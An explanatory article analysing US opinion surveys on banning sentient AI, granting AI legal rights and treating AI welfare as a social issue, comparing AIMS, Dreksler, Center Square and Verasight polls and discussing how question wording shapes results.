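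People who want a ban also tend to want a slowdown. The two scores have a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bullock and colleagues therefore modeled the two scores together using seemingly unrelated regression, which uses the link between the unexplained parts of the two outcomes to make both estimates more precise. Demographic traits and exposure to AI alone explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and then adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

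The coefficients below are standardised. A coefficient of 0.59 means that when two people differ by one standard deviation on the predictor and are alike on everything else in the model, their expected scores differ by 0.59 standard deviations.

| Predictor | Slowdown, before adding risk | Ban, before adding risk | Slowdown, full model | Ban, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
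| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Perceived risk predicts support for bans far more strongly than any other factor. One standard deviation of perceived risk is 1.62 points on the seven-point scale, roughly the distance from neutral to a point between "somewhat agree" and "agree". A person who is that much more worried than an otherwise similar person scores about one point higher on support for bans (0.59 × 1.63 ≈ 0.96). Trust in companies stops predicting opposition to bans once the model includes risk, probably because people who trust the companies see less danger and therefore less need for a ban.

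Bullock and colleagues say that people with more trust in government favour regulation, and their coefficients are positive when other factors are held equal. In the raw data, though, their index of trust in government has almost no correlation with support for bans (−0.01). The single question about trusting governments has a correlation of −0.20, so people who trust governments more are slightly less likely to want a ban. This happens because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI, and people with those kinds of trust tend to oppose bans. The positive effect appears only when comparing people who trust companies and AI equally.

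Demographic differences were small. Before adjusting for trust and risk, older people, women, conservatives and people with higher incomes were somewhat more supportive of bans, and Asian Americans were less supportive than other racial and ethnic groups. Education made no difference. Exposure to AI predicted less support for a slowdown but had no significant effect on support for bans.

The large coefficient for risk is weaker evidence about why people support banning sentient AI than it may appear. Two of the three statements in the ban score are about intelligence and computing power, and the coefficients apply to the average of all three. More importantly, every statement in the risk score is about harm to humans. Although Metzinger's moratorium partly inspired the ban questions, Bullock and colleagues included no measure of concern that AI might suffer. They could therefore test whether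 fear for humans is associated with support for bans, which it is, but not whether concern for AI is too. More than half of the variation in the ban score remains unexplained, so such concern could also play a part.

Some of the link between perceived risk and support for bans may also come from the question format. Agreeing with any statement in either score raises that score, so a person who tends to agree with survey statements will look both worried and in favour of bans. The slowdown score includes one statement worded the other way, which may partly explain its lower coefficient for risk. The format can't explain the whole link, because respondents also rated their trust in AI systems by agreeing with statements, and those who agreed were less likely to support bans. A survey taken at one moment also can't establish what causes the link. Fear of AI may lead people to want it banned,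 but people who dislike AI for some other reason may agree with any negative statement about it.

The mean response to the sentience ban was 4.82 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, which indicates mild support on average. This is compatible with 69.5% agreement because the percentage counts "somewhat agree" the same as stronger agreement, and opponents pull the mean down.

### Should anyone build it?

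Support for a ban was much lower when Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI with subjective experience. Respondents responded to statements about what governments and AI developers should do about such systems, and could choose a neutral answer.

| Statement | Public agree | Public disagree | AI researchers agree | AI researchers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build such systems | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
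| Developers should actively try to avoid building them | 44% | 26% | 27% | 52% |
| Developers should actively try to build them | 27% | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Governments should ban them | 31% | 41% | 15% | 66% |
| Governments should discourage their development and deployment | 41% | 27% | 24% | 55% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 66% | 17% | 41% | 40% |

None of the statements against creating such systems has majority support among the public, and more people oppose a government ban than support one. Dreksler and colleagues note the contrast with AIMS. Part of the difference comes from the neutral option in their survey. About a fifth of the public chose "neither agree nor disagree" on the ban, and another 7% said they didn't know. Excluding both groups, to imitate how AIMS reports its results, raises support for a government ban from 31% to 43% and agreement that developers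 should never build such systems from 41% to 57%. The second figure happens to equal the 57% of Prolific respondents who supported the AIMS ban later in 2024. The conversion is rough because nobody knows how the neutral group would have answered if they had to choose.

Even after the conversion, fewer than half support a government ban. Within the survey, 41% think that developers should never build such systems, but only 31% want governments to forbid it. Some people evidently think that building a conscious machine would be wrong but don't want the state to prohibit it. The AIMS statement mentions a "global ban" but doesn't specify who would impose or enforce it. Respondents may agree with it just to express the view that nobody should build such systems. If so, the AIMS figures measure disapproval better than they measure demand for legislation.

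Two-thirds of respondents agreed that governments should pass regulation now, and 70% rejected the idea that they should never do so. A larger share, 85%, agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now to avoid harms and risks. That statement didn't specify who might be harmed, so respondents could have agreed because they worried about harm from AI or harm to it. Dreksler and colleagues say their results can't separate concern for humans from concern for AI systems, and they recommend that future surveys do so.

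The AI researchers are much more permissive than the public. Only 15% would have governments ban sentient AI, and more agree than disagree that developers should actively try to build it. The public is more supportive of government restrictions overall, including discouragement, regulation and bans, but the researchers were even more likely than the public to reject the idea that governments should never regulate (78%).

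### Slowing AI down

Far more pollsters ask about slowing or pausing AI in general than about sentience. In the 2023 supplement, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast and 2.5% said it was too slow. About 71% supported public campaigns to slow it down, and about the same share supported government regulation to do so. Anthis and colleagues also repeated a question by the polling firm YouGov on a six-month pause, which an open letter had called for that March, and found 69.1% in favour, compared with YouGov's 69%. When they presented the critics' view of the pause instead of its supporters' arguments, 65.9% supported it.

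In September 2026, Politico, CBS News with YouGov, Reuters with Ipsos, and AP-NORC polled Americans on slowing or pausing AI. None of these polls is known to have asked about sentience.

Polls about slowing AI down are a poor substitute for polls about banning sentient AI. People who want a slowdown tend to want bans as well, but a correlation of 0.64 means that the two attitudes share only about two-fifths of their variation (0.64² ≈ 0.41), and just one of the three statements in the ban score is about sentience. Someone who wants to slow AI down to save jobs has no particular reason to care whether it can feel, and people who agree with Metzinger might be happy for AI to advance quickly as long as it isn't sentient. Until Sentience Institute publishes its 2025 wave, the 66% from late 2024 is the most recent national figure for a ban on sentient AI itself.

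## Support for giving AI legal rights

Most Americans with an opinion don't support legal rights for AI. In 2021, 37.2% of AIMS respondents agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", and Anthis and colleagues report 37.7% for 2023. Support for a "bill of rights" for AI was similar in 2023, at 39.4%. A person can consistently support both legal rights and a ban on creating sentient AI, since the rights would matter only if somebody created it despite the ban.

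Support for rights rose 0.5 points between the two waves, with a standard error of about 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.4 to 4.4). Support therefore looks flat over a period when fear of AI grew. Pauketat and colleagues have released the 2024 answers as a public data file.

As with the ban, the published percentages leave out people with no opinion, who made up 14.5% of the 2021 sample on this statement. Putting them back gives:

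37.2% × (1 − 0.145) ≈ 32%.

On that base, 32% of the sample supported legal rights, 54% opposed them and 14% had no opinion.

Even the lower figure is more than twice what forecasters expected. Pauketat reports that the 30 Metaculus volunteers who predicted this result had a median forecast of 14.8%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 8.1% to 25%. Metaculus's weighted forecast was slightly less accurate, at 14.2%. Perhaps the forecasters were picturing the robots and chatbots of the day, whereas the statement was about machines that can feel.

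People could agree with the statement without wanting to give rights to a chatbot. In 2021, 18% of respondents thought that some AI was already sentient. Even if all of them were among the 32% who supported legal rights, more than two-fifths of supporters weren't convinced that any existing AI would qualify. For these supporters, the statement was about how the law should treat sentient AI if it arrived.

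### Two commercial polls

The Center Square found far less support in its June 2026 poll of registered voters. 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, while 77% said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans and 12% weren't sure.

Support was nearly the same across party lines, at 11% among Republicans, 11% among Democrats and 12% among "true independents", the voters who don't lean towards either party. Only 297 voters were true independents, so their figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

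Support varied more by age and race, reaching 21% among voters aged 18 to 29 and 24% among Black voters. Of Black voters, 62% chose the tool option and 14% were unsure. The Center Square doesn't give the size of either group. If Black voters made up an eighth of the sample, or about 320 people, their margin of error would be close to 5 points, too small to explain a result more than twice the average.

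Support was 11% in both parties, but this match may hide differences within them. If a fifth of the Democratic respondents were Black, and 24% of them favoured rights, like Black voters in general, then support among the other Democrats would be only about 8%, which is below the Republican figure. This example relies on a guess about the make-up of the sample.

In The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* (2026), 45% of the same voters thought the government regulated AI too little, 23% about the right amount and 13% too much. The statement that 77% chose is partly about control. Voters who want humans to stay in charge of AI, but also want the law to forbid torturing it, had no answer that fitted, and most would presumably have chosen the statement that AI is a tool. Mike Noble, whose firm ran the poll, took the result to mean that Americans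 won't accept AI getting rights or being "considered humans" any time soon, but the poll had no option for supporting AI rights without considering AI human.

In a September 2025 Verasight survey, 38% of respondents said that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations, which was the most popular answer. Another 8% said that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, bringing support for some kind of legal rights to 46%. Of the rest, 34% wanted no legal rights for AI whatever its capability, and 20% weren't sure.

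All 353 of these people had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support. According to Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* (2025), 22% of US adults had done so, 74% never had and 4% preferred not to say. The supporters of AI rights in this group therefore make up about a tenth of all adults (0.22 × 0.46 ≈ 0.10), and the national figure depends mostly on people Verasight didn't ask. Within the group, the 12-point lead for some rights over none is barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

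More surprisingly, only 8% of people who have confided in a chatbot want AI to have human-like rights, even though they are about as likely as anyone to feel that a chatbot is sentient.

### What a legal right could mean

Most survey questions about legal rights for AI don't specify which rights. American law can protect something without giving it legal powers. Every state has laws against cruelty to animals, so a prosecutor can charge someone who beats a dog, but the dog can't sue its owner.

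In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults about three kinds of legal status for AI that can feel pleasure or pain: general legal protection (how far the law should look after a group's interests), legal personhood, and standing (the ability to bring a lawsuit). For comparison, they also asked about eight other groups: people inside and outside the country's jurisdiction, people in the near and the far future, corporations, unions, animals and the environment.

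About a third of respondents would grant sentient AI personhood in at least some cases, and about a third would grant it standing. Both shares were lower than for any other group. However, respondents wanted more general protection for sentient AI than for corporations, though less than for every other group.

Whether people rank corporations above sentient AI therefore depends on the question. People seem to accept that a company can go to court because that is how business works, but they care little about the company for its own sake. They have somewhat more sympathy for a machine that can suffer but are reluctant to let it sue. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people don't base legal status on the capacity for pleasure and pain alone. This suggests that discovering sentience in a machine would not settle the legal question for the public.

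They also found that liberals were more willing than conservatives to grant sentient AI protection and personhood. The Center Square's poll found no such difference between Democrats and Republicans. The two results can be reconciled because ideology and party aren't the same thing, and because differences between groups tend to shrink when hardly anyone in any group supports the idea.

Law professors are no more supportive of legal rights for AI than the public. Martínez and Winter describe an earlier survey of 500 law professors in the English-speaking world, in which just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving standing to sentient AI, assuming that it existed. Asked what the law already is, just over 6% of professors at leading US law schools thought that any AI counted as a person under it. The professors also thought the law should protect sentient AI less than animals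 or the environment.

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 people online for their first impressions of 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. The European Parliament had proposed a few years earlier that advanced robots could become "electronic persons", and the researchers wanted to know what people outside the debate thought of the idea. Participants favoured a right against cruel treatment but mostly rejected the other ten. A follow-up with 164 US residents, chosen to be more representative of the population, gave similar results.

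*Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2021) surveyed 439 people and found that they were more willing to let robots have access to energy and software updates than to let them vote or own property. A machine needs power as an animal needs food, and granting it doesn't weaken anyone's political position, whereas robots that could vote or own property would compete with people.

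The distinction between protection and power helps explain a gap within AIMS. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, almost twice the share who supported legal rights, so at least a third of those with opinions must think it deserves respect but not legal rights. Some may believe that manners and conscience are enough without legal rights. Others may have read "legal rights" as something close to citizenship, and would have supported a law against cruelty if the survey had described one. Given Lima and colleagues' results, this second group is probably large. But support for a law against cruelty doesn't prove moral concern for AI, because some people may want the law only for the sake of other people.

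Legal personhood also involves duties, which Americans are much more willing to assign to AI than rights. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public and AI researchers were both divided over what rights or protections AI with subjective experience should receive. But majorities in both groups agreed that such systems should treat others well, behave ethically and be accountable for what they do. An AI probably could not be legally accountable without some features of personhood, such as assets from which to pay damages. But respondents may have meant instead that a company should answer for its product, or that someone should switch off an AI that behaves badly. Verasight's option of limited rights mentioned both protections and obligations, so some of the 38% who chose it may have cared mainly about the obligations.

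Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025, which had not become law by the start of 2026, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. The three enacted laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, which suggests that their sponsors were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI. A state that denies personhood to dogs can still punish cruelty to them, so laws of this kind would leave room for a right against cruel treatment, the one right for AI that participants in the study by Lima and colleagues favoured.

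### Why one survey finds 38% and another 11%

People can cite the AIMS survey to claim that Americans are surprisingly open to AI rights, or The Center Square's poll to claim that they overwhelmingly reject them. The table shows how the questions differed.

| Survey | Who answered | AI in question | How people answered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | US adults | Sentient | Agreed or disagreed with one statement on legal rights | 37.7% of those with an opinion |
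| Martínez and Winter, published 2021 | US adults | Sentient | Whether to grant personhood in no, some or more cases | About a third |
| Verasight, 2025 | Adults who had used AI for emotional support | Advanced | Chose human-like rights, limited rights, no rights or "not sure" | 8% human-like, 38% limited |
| The Center Square, 2026 | Registered voters | Advanced | Chose a tool, eligibility for rights or personhood, or "not sure" | 11% |

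Part of the gap exists because The Center Square's percentages include the 12% who weren't sure, while the AIMS percentages exclude people with no opinion. If the "no opinion" share was the same in 2023 as in 2021, about 32% of all AIMS respondents supported rights, which reduces the gap from 27 points to 21.

The difference in population can't account for much of the rest of the gap. Registered voters tend to be older than other adults, and older voters are less supportive of AI rights, so a poll of all adults would probably have found somewhat more support. But no age group in The Center Square's poll exceeded 21%, so a different mix of ages couldn't have raised the total above 21%, which is still below the AIMS figure. This assumes that unregistered adults don't think very differently from registered voters of the same age, which the poll didn't test.

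About a third of Martínez and Winter's respondents accepted personhood for sentient AI in at least some cases, which is close to the AIMS result for legal rights. So the word "personhood" doesn't by itself reduce support to 11%, though it may well put people off because it sounds like a claim that the machine is human. A question about personhood for all sentient AI would presumably have found less support, since "in at least some cases" is an easy condition to meet.

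Sentience is a more promising explanation. The AIMS statement concerns AI that can feel, whereas "advanced" AI in The Center Square's poll could just mean a very good chatbot. Most people don't believe that current chatbots feel anything, so they have little reason to give them rights. Support is also lower in AIMS when a statement leaves out the word "sentient". A person who thinks that only beings that can suffer need rights could consistently agree with the AIMS statement and choose the tool option in the voter poll.

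The answer options probably matter at least as much. AIMS presents one favourable statement and counts even weak agreement as support. Some people will agree because they tend to agree with statements. The Center Square offered rights as an alternative to human control, which is popular.

Verasight's results show how much omitting an answer option could change measured support for rights. If the firm had dropped the limited-rights option, the same 353 people would have had to choose among the others. Support for rights would have been 8% if everyone who wanted limited rights had switched to "no rights" or "not sure", and 46% if they had all switched to human-like rights. The gap between The Center Square's and AIMS's results fits within that range, so a gap that large could arise without any difference in opinion.

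A real fall in support between 2023 and 2026 could also explain part of the gap. AIMS shows no change before mid-2023, but the public argument over legal personhood intensified only in early 2026. No known poll asked The Center Square's question in earlier years, so such a fall can't be ruled out.

The existing data can't separate the effects of sentience, answer format and date, because all three changed together. A single experiment could separate the first two by randomly splitting one sample into four groups. Two groups would read about sentient AI and two about advanced AI. In each pair, one group would rate a statement and the other would choose between giving AI rights and treating it as a tool. With a sample as large as The Center Square's, each group would have about 650 people, enough to detect differences of roughly 5 percentage points.

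For now, the most plausible reading is that the surveys mostly describe the same public. Roughly a third of Americans accept legal rights for a machine that can feel, at least when they don't have to give anything up. About a tenth choose rights over human control when they have to pick one and the question doesn't mention feelings. People who support rights in the first case but not the second are of most interest for policy, because they might support a narrow protective law but would probably oppose anything that gave AI systems a say in how humans treat them.

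### How firm these opinions are

Lima and colleagues also tested whether information would change people's minds. Some participants learned about non-human entities that already have legal personhood, such as corporations and, in some countries, parts of nature. Others read corrections of common misconceptions about the proposal. Both kinds of information made people more favourable to it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) reports that the examples of non-human legal persons changed the views of 16.6% of participants who had opposed personhood for AI.

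If the same information had the same effect on AIMS respondents, support would rise from 32% to 41%. Opponents made up 54% of the 2021 sample, so about 9% of all respondents would switch to support (0.54 × 0.166 ≈ 0.09). That would be a large effect for a few sentences of text, but support would still fall short of a majority.

The effect makes sense if many people reject AI personhood because they think "person" means "human being". Learning that a shipping company is a legal person would then make the idea seem less absurd. But the participants heard only one side. In a campaign for AI rights, opponents would make their own arguments, such as Yoshua Bengio's warning about shutting down dangerous systems, and these would presumably persuade some people who now support rights. The participants also answered minutes after reading the text, so their answers don't show what they would think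 a month later.

Fernandez and colleagues think the result suggests that education could increase moral consideration for AI, but they doubt how far people would act on it. They compare AI with farmed animals. Many people believe these animals are sentient and would rather they didn't live in factory farms, yet few stop buying the products. Legal rights for AI could require similar sacrifices, since users would lose much of what they pay for if they couldn't delete a sentient assistant or make it work without pause. None of the surveys mentioned such sacrifices, and Fernandez and colleagues note that the results of a similar Sentience Institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate. This is especially worrying because the AIMS statement on legal rights comes from a set modelled on the institute's work on animal farming.

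Experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, don't expect a large majority to support AI rights even after such systems exist. The survey behind *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) had 67 participants, about 50 of whom answered the questions on public opinion. Their median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist ten years after the first one is created. They expected 50% to favour basic protection from harm and only 30% to favour civil rights beyond that. Surveys of ordinary people also find much more support for protecting AI than for giving it anything like citizenship.

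The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 38% in AIMS, because "legal rights" could include basic protection, which the experts' question about civil rights excluded. But the experts forecast that half of the public will refuse even basic protection in a world where most people believe that digital minds exist. If they are right, belief in machine experience will lead fewer people to support protection than advocates might hope. The experts may be wrong, as the Metaculus volunteers were about 2021.

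The experts disagreed most about whether the rights of digital minds would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics. Their median estimate was a 37.5% chance, but the middle half of their answers spanned almost 59 percentage points.

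## AI welfare as a social issue

In the 2021 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues found that 81.6% of respondents agreed that sentient AI deserves protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on it, but only 30.3% agreed that the welfare of AI is "one of the most important social issues in the world today". A person can hold the first view without the second, since sentient machines may not exist yet and the world has many other problems.

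Three in ten is still a large share for a cause that most respondents had probably never discussed. Pauketat reports that the median forecast of this result among the 37 Metaculus volunteers was 3.7%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 1.5% to 6.7%. The actual figure was eight times the median. The volunteers also underestimated support for a ban and for legal rights, but only by a factor of about two and a half.

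Perhaps the forecasters read the statement more literally than the respondents did. 4% seems a reasonable, even high, estimate of how many Americans would put AI welfare near the top of a list of the world's problems. But respondents rated one statement at a time, so they could also agree that animal welfare and the environment were among the most important issues.

Suppose a survey covers 20 issues and each respondent agrees that ten of them are among the most important. The average issue would get 50% agreement, but only 5% of respondents could name it as the single most important. People who agree with a statement like this are willing to call the issue important, but they may not give it priority over others.

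Including the 11.9% of respondents who had no opinion lowers the 30.3% to about 27%. Pauketat and colleagues write that one-quarter of people agreed in 2021, which is closer to this lower figure.

Opinion on the statement barely moved over the next year and a half. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that 29.8% agreed with the same words in the 2023 supplement. The half-point difference is well within the standard error of about 1.9 points. However, the supplement asked about risks and safety before asking about the treatment of AI. A real rise in concern could have offset any drop in agreement caused by this order, but it is simpler to suppose that concern changed little and the order had little effect.

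### Welfare and safety

In the same supplement, 72.4% called AI safety "one of the most important issues in the world today", 43 points more than agreed with the statement about AI welfare. The gap shows that far more Americans see AI as a source of danger than as a possible victim. It is better evidence than either percentage alone, because a general tendency to agree with survey statements would raise both figures. Only the welfare statement includes the word "social", but that difference can hardly account for such a large gap.

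AIMS doesn't ask respondents to choose between AI safety, AI welfare, health care and the cost of living, so its results, even the 72.4%, don't show how many people would put any of these issues first. For AI welfare, 29.8% would almost certainly be far too high an estimate of that share. Dreksler and colleagues similarly warn that answers to their own survey can misrepresent how people weigh an issue against other concerns and how likely they are to act on it.

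Fear of AI may also reduce concern for its welfare. In the supplement, people who saw AI as threatening, or who supported bans on its development, tended to attribute less mind to language models and to care less about how humans treat them. Pauketat and colleagues worry that constant news about the risks of AI could make people less willing to give it moral consideration. They write that more caution was associated with less moral consideration in every wave of AIMS.

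In the first wave of the survey, in 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between moral consideration of sentient AI and caution, defined as support for banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. More cautious people did, however, expect AI welfare to be a less important issue in the future, and they saw less need for advocacy. Between 2021 and 2023, the perceived threat from AI rose significantly, while support for protecting AI fell only slightly, and the declines could be due to chance. If more cautious people do tend to be less concerned for AI, the effect was too weak to show up clearly in national opinion, even during a period of major AI news.

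The two attitudes needn't conflict, since someone may want strict controls on dangerous AI and also want companies not to make it suffer. But a person who opposes ever creating sentient AI has little reason to plan for its welfare, and that alone could produce some of the negative correlation.

### How much people would do for AI

Support falls as the statements ask for more.

| Statement | Survey | Agree |
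|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI deserves protection from people who enjoy hurting it | Main 2021 | 81.6% |
| It is right to protect sentient AI from vindictive or retaliatory punishment | Main 2021 | 75.8% |
| Physically damaging sentient AI without its consent is wrong | Main 2021 | 67.8% |
| Scientific research should have safeguards for the well-being of sentient AI | Main 2023 | 65.2% |
| Support for welfare standards for sentient AI | Main 2021 | 59.0% |
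| Sentient AI deserves to be included in the moral circle | Main 2021 | 48.3% |
| Support for a global ban on using sentient AI for labour without its consent | Main 2023 | 47.9% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | Supplement 2023 | 29.8% |

People can disapprove of a sadist without giving anything up. Research safeguards would burden mainly laboratories. A ban on labour without consent would affect nearly everything that people pay AI companies for, and support for it falls just short of a majority. Support for legal rights is lower, at about 37%. Agreeing with the last statement means giving AI welfare public attention that other causes also need.

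The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests count morally. AIMS didn't define the term for respondents, so some may have opposed including sentient AI because they weren't sure what the term meant.

The statements differ in more than cost. Someone who agrees with the first may be condemning the person who enjoys causing pain, whatever they think of the machine. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that words like "torture" can prompt people to give the socially acceptable answer. They also suggest that the labour ban may have lost support because people don't see how a machine could consent. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the statement about physical damage also mentions consent and has about 20 points more support. People seem to object more readily to physically damaging a sentient machine than to putting it to work.

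Three statements in the 2023 supplement are easier to compare because they all begin, "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| What "we must" do | Agree |
|---|---|
| Ensure that we don't cause unnecessary suffering | 67.9% |
| Pay more attention to their welfare | 56.9% |
| Respect their personhood | 50.4% |

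The imagined machine is the same here and only the demand changes, but support still drops by 17.5 points. The last figure is within the 3-point margin of error of an even split.

The first demand, about unnecessary suffering, is very weak. Hardly anyone favours unnecessary suffering, and a company could accept the statement and still argue that whatever its models went through was necessary. Even so, nearly a third of respondents with an opinion didn't agree with it. Some may have rejected the premise, since someone sure that a language model could never suffer may see no point in promising to treat it well. The demand about personhood sounds much stronger, but it doesn't mention the law, and respondents could have taken it to mean little more than courtesy.

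These answers also help explain why so few people call AI welfare a major issue. In the same sample, 56.9% thought we must pay more attention to the welfare of language models if they become able to suffer, but only 29.8% thought AI welfare was among the most important issues today. The first statement is easier to agree with because AI welfare now gets almost no attention. Still, the difference suggests that many Americans think AI welfare would matter if there were AI systems that can suffer.

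Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers. In the same survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system with subjective experience will exist by 2100 was 60%, which is lower than its median threshold.

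The comparison is loose, because a forecast about whether any such system will exist differs from confidence about a particular one, and a future system might provide much better evidence than we have now. The thresholds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, so a sizeable minority would start to care at much lower odds. But the typical answer is far from the position of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which holds that a realistic possibility of experience is reason enough for precautions. Advocates who rely on that argument can't assume the public already accepts it.

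Support is lower again when people would have to do something themselves. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found little willingness to join a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AI. Respondents were more willing to have governments and companies fund research that protects it. The same is probably true of many good causes, but it is a reason not to assume that the 81.6% at the top of the first table would take action on the issue.

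### Animals, the environment and businesses

In the Dreksler survey, more of the public supported than opposed protecting AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Respondents were also more likely to agree than disagree that such systems deserve respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Both the public and the AI researchers were divided on whether society should protect the welfare of these systems for their own sake.

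This is a low position for a being defined in the question as able to experience the world, since people protect businesses mainly for the sake of owners, workers and customers. Martínez and Winter's respondents also ranked sentient AI low for general legal protection.

The public was more supportive than the researchers of what Dreksler and colleagues call computing rights, which include updates and maintenance, access to energy, and self-development. Of the public, 49% agreed that AI with subjective experience should have these rights, compared with 35% of the researchers.

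In a second comparison, AIMS respondents in both 2021 and 2023 rated AI welfare as less important than the welfare of animals or the environment. They rated the statement about the most important social issues first for "robots/AIs", then later in the survey for "animals" and "the environment". Because the same people rated all three versions, differences between samples can't affect the result.

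The researchers measure the size of this difference with generalised eta squared, the share of the total variation in ratings explained by the subject of the statement. It would be 0 if AI, animals and the environment had the same average rating, and 1 if the subject explained all the variation.

| Statement | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare is one of the most important social issues | 0.335 | 0.294 |
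| Deserves to be included in the moral circle | 0.240 | 0.254 |

About a third of the variation in the importance ratings in 2021 came from the subject of the statement, and the rest came from differences between people and inconsistency in their answers. That is a very large effect for a survey. In the same wave, respondents rated how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of AI, from factory robots and video game characters to exact digital copies of human brains. The kind of AI accounted for less than 5% of the variation in those ratings. The scales differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between an AI and an animal evidently matters more to people than the difference between one kind of AI and another.

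In both years, responses differed more by subject on importance than on membership of the moral circle. Some people may accept that sentient AI counts morally but not think it urgent, which would explain this pattern. The wording could also explain it, because the moral-circle statement specifies "sentient" robots and AIs while the importance statement doesn't.

AI's last place is unsurprising, since animals that can suffer exist in enormous numbers and everyone has encountered some. In 2021, an average of 17.0% of respondents chose "no opinion" on the statements about the treatment of AI, compared with 4.0% for animals and 5.2% for the environment. Most people with an opinion disagreed that AI welfare is a top issue, so counting the "no opinion" answers as neutral raises AI's average and makes the gap look smaller.

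The Dreksler survey recruited its public sample from Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found less moral concern for AI in 2024 among Prolific participants than in their panel sample. Using Prolific may therefore have lowered support for AI somewhat, but it can't explain why AI ranked below animals and the environment, because the order was the same in the AIMS panels.

The three causes don't seem to compete for the same people. Respondents who showed more moral consideration for animals and the environment tended to show more for sentient AI, and vegans showed more than others. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern for one kind of being may spill over to another. The pattern could also arise because some people extend moral consideration widely, or because they tend to agree with statements about it. A campaign for AI welfare would probably find its first supporters among people who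 already care about farmed animals, but that wouldn't make the wider public see the two causes as equally pressing.

### What people expect

The main AIMS waves also ask respondents to imagine a future in which sentient AI is widespread, and to rate from 1 to 5 how true various things are of it. The mean rating for the importance of AI welfare as a social issue was 2.94, almost exactly the midpoint. In 2021, the mean was 3.26 for whether people exploit AI for its labour and 3.40 for whether they use it in scientific and medical research. The mean for the importance of reducing the overall percentage of unhappy sentient AIs was 3.08.

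The 2.94 is hard to interpret because "important social issue" could be a prediction about what people in that world will care about or a judgment about what they ought to care about. Someone who expects humans to make billions of machines miserable and ignore the matter might answer 1 on the first reading and 5 on the second. The question about unhappy AIs is odd in a different way, because creating many happy AIs could reduce the percentage without helping any of the unhappy ones.

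AIMS also asks respondents to guess how many years it will be until AI welfare becomes an important social issue. The institute reports the median answer, which excludes everyone who thinks this will never happen, so it can't show how many people expect it to. Many respondents gave dates very far in the future.

Comparing the medians for 2021 and 2023 would be risky too, because the researchers swapped the codes for "never" and "already". Respondents entered 0 for "never" and −1 for "already" in 2021, and the reverse in 2023. A hasty respondent who typed 0 to mean "now" would have been left out of the 2021 median but would have lowered the 2023 one.

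*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) used the answers of 2,401 people from these two waves to study where such expectations come from. "World-making" is the paper's term for how people produce the future through culture, design, engineering, policy and social interaction. In its model, people's psychology and culture influence what they expect of the future, and those expectations also influence their psychology. Together, these affect what people do, such as joining a social movement, passing a law or choosing how to design a machine.

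For example, someone raised on stories about robot servants may expect humans to exploit sentient AI. Under the model, that expectation could make exploitation seem normal, so that the person doesn't bother to support a law against it, or it could alarm them into campaigning for one.

The paper also discusses opposite predictions about mind perception. People who see more mind in today's AI might expect sentient AI to be treated better, because seeing a mind in something goes with caring about it. They might instead expect worse treatment if they think of how humans treat animals that plainly have minds, or if human-like machines make people more protective of human uniqueness.

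On average, expectations were mixed. Pauketat and colleagues analysed six forecasts, which covered labour, cruelty, research, welfare, advocacy and the reduction of unhappiness. Mind perception, political orientation and the tendency to attribute human qualities to non-human things each predicted all six. Techno-animism, the belief that technological things can have spirits, predicted five. These results show which traits are associated with people's expectations, but they are weaker support for any particular explanation, since the paper gave reasons to expect an effect in either direction.

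AIMS didn't record what respondents went on to do, so any link between their expectations and their actions has to be inferred from other research. Pauketat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's attitudes to the environment were more closely tied to their intentions when they thought ten years ahead instead of one month. In another study, prompting people to picture the distant future increased their support for legal reform to protect humans living more than a thousand years from now. Neither study was about AI, and they measured intentions and opinions, not actions such as voting or donating.

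In 2021, people who read and watched more about robots and AI gave different answers on seven of nine questions about what they expected in the future. People who owned an AI or robotic device did not differ significantly from those who didn't on any of the nine. But these devices were often robotic vacuum cleaners or home assistants, which give their owners little reason to think about suffering, so the result may not hold for people who now talk with a chatbot every day.

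## How support varies with beliefs about sentience

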